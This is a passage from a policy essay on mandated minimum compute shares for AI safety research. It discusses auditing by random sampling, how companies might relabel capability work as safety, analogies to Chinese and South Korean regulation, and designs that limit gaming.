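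The random sample of 30 non-capability projects in each disclosure would be a useful check. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to appear in it. If a fraction *m* of the compute labelled non-capability was really used for capability work, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is roughly 1 − (1 − *m*)³⁰.

| Share of the compute that is mislabelled | Chance of a mislabelled project in one sample | Chance if readers recognise only half of them |
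|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 96% |

With a new sample every two weeks, even 2 percent would almost certainly show up within a year. But sampling works only for projects that a reader can recognise from a short description, and the hardest cases are dual-purpose projects that people would still disagree about after reading the code.

Dean and Larsen describe several ways to defeat their basic scheme. They particularly worry that a company could do capability work on compute outside its records or under another label. Both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive, if managers under pressure keep choosing the convenient interpretation. Executives could also lie, or staff could hide work from them.

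If the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen expect with stronger auditing means 6 percent of all compute, it is small enough for their purpose of confirming a large cut in capability research. It would also be tolerable for checking a safety minimum of 25 percent, but useless for checking one of 5 percent, because the error could be larger than the whole requirement.

Accounting rules can also discourage useful work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that standards should leave little room for gaming but should not penalise companies for reducing risk. These aims can conflict. If auditors count every project whose purpose is unclear as capability spending, a company has less room to relabel capability work as safety, but it may drop a dual-purpose project that would have made its models much safer, because the project no longer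 counts towards the required minimum.

### What a minimum share can still achieve

Despite these problems, a minimum can stop companies from undercutting one another by spending less on safety. For this reason, China requires builders to list safety money separately in their bids and forbids them to reduce it to win the contract. On a housing project worth 100 million yuan, the required amount is 3 million, so without the rule a builder that skimped on safety could underbid a careful one by up to 3 percent.

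AI developers can face the same problem. Suppose two of them each value a larger safety programme at $2 billion. The programme would cost each of them $1 billion if both adopted it, but $3 billion if only one did, because that one would fall behind. Neither will adopt it alone, although each would gain $1 billion if both did. A legal minimum that required both to adopt it would secure that gain, even if regulators learned nothing about how seriously either company takes risk.

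However, the rule must cover the rivals that matter, and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The United States therefore has some room to impose a minimum alone, but not indefinitely.

A minimum can also protect safety teams from their own managers. OpenAI's executives could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips because nothing forced them to agree. A legal minimum of 20 percent would have required them to give the compute to someone doing safety research, which would have strengthened the position of any team that could use it well.

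### Designs that limit relabelling

The amount of real safety research a required minimum produces depends partly on how high the minimum is. Suppose a company already does 6 units of safety research and could relabel up to 4 units of other work as safety before the risk of getting caught made real research the better option. Only a minimum above 10 units would then lead it to do more safety research.

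| Required safety research | Relabelled | Extra real research |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 4 | 15 |

A small increase might therefore lead the company only to relabel existing spending, while a large one would force it to do more research. Chen and colleagues reached a related conclusion about the Chinese tax break, finding that where relabelling is common, a threshold that firms must reach works better than a tax credit for every extra yuan of reported R&D. This is a problem for the plan to start at 5 percent and raise the minimum later. A low minimum is a good way to test audits, but it could appear to fail, or to succeed easily, for reasons that wouldn't apply at 25 percent.

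Better audits help at any level of requirement. If they reduced the amount the company could relabel from 4 units to 1, a requirement of 10 would produce 3 units of extra research instead of none. Auditors should choose some companies and projects at random, unlike the South Korean inspectors, who mostly went where accidents had happened. They should also check whether some other category of research shrinks just as safety research reaches the minimum, which is the method that exposed the Chinese firms.

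One approach, based on the Chinese work safety rule, is to exclude spending on whatever a company would have to do anyway. For an AI company, this might mean ordinary reliability work and the security that protects its trade secrets. But the exclusions would have to change as the technology does, and a long list would leave out some work that does reduce risk. Publishing results makes exclusions less necessary. It also helps against padding, since outside researchers can see when a company has used a lot of computing time and learned nothing, though they can't make the company do better work.

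Spending outside the company is the hardest to relabel. If a company gives a quarter of its compute to independent researchers, it can't use the same chips to train its next model. A tax on AI chips that pays for safety research, as Jones suggests, would go further and let someone else choose the projects. The people awarding the grants would then have to tell safety research from capability research, but they have less reason to get it wrong on purpose. They would still depend on the companies for access to the most advanced models, which most need study.
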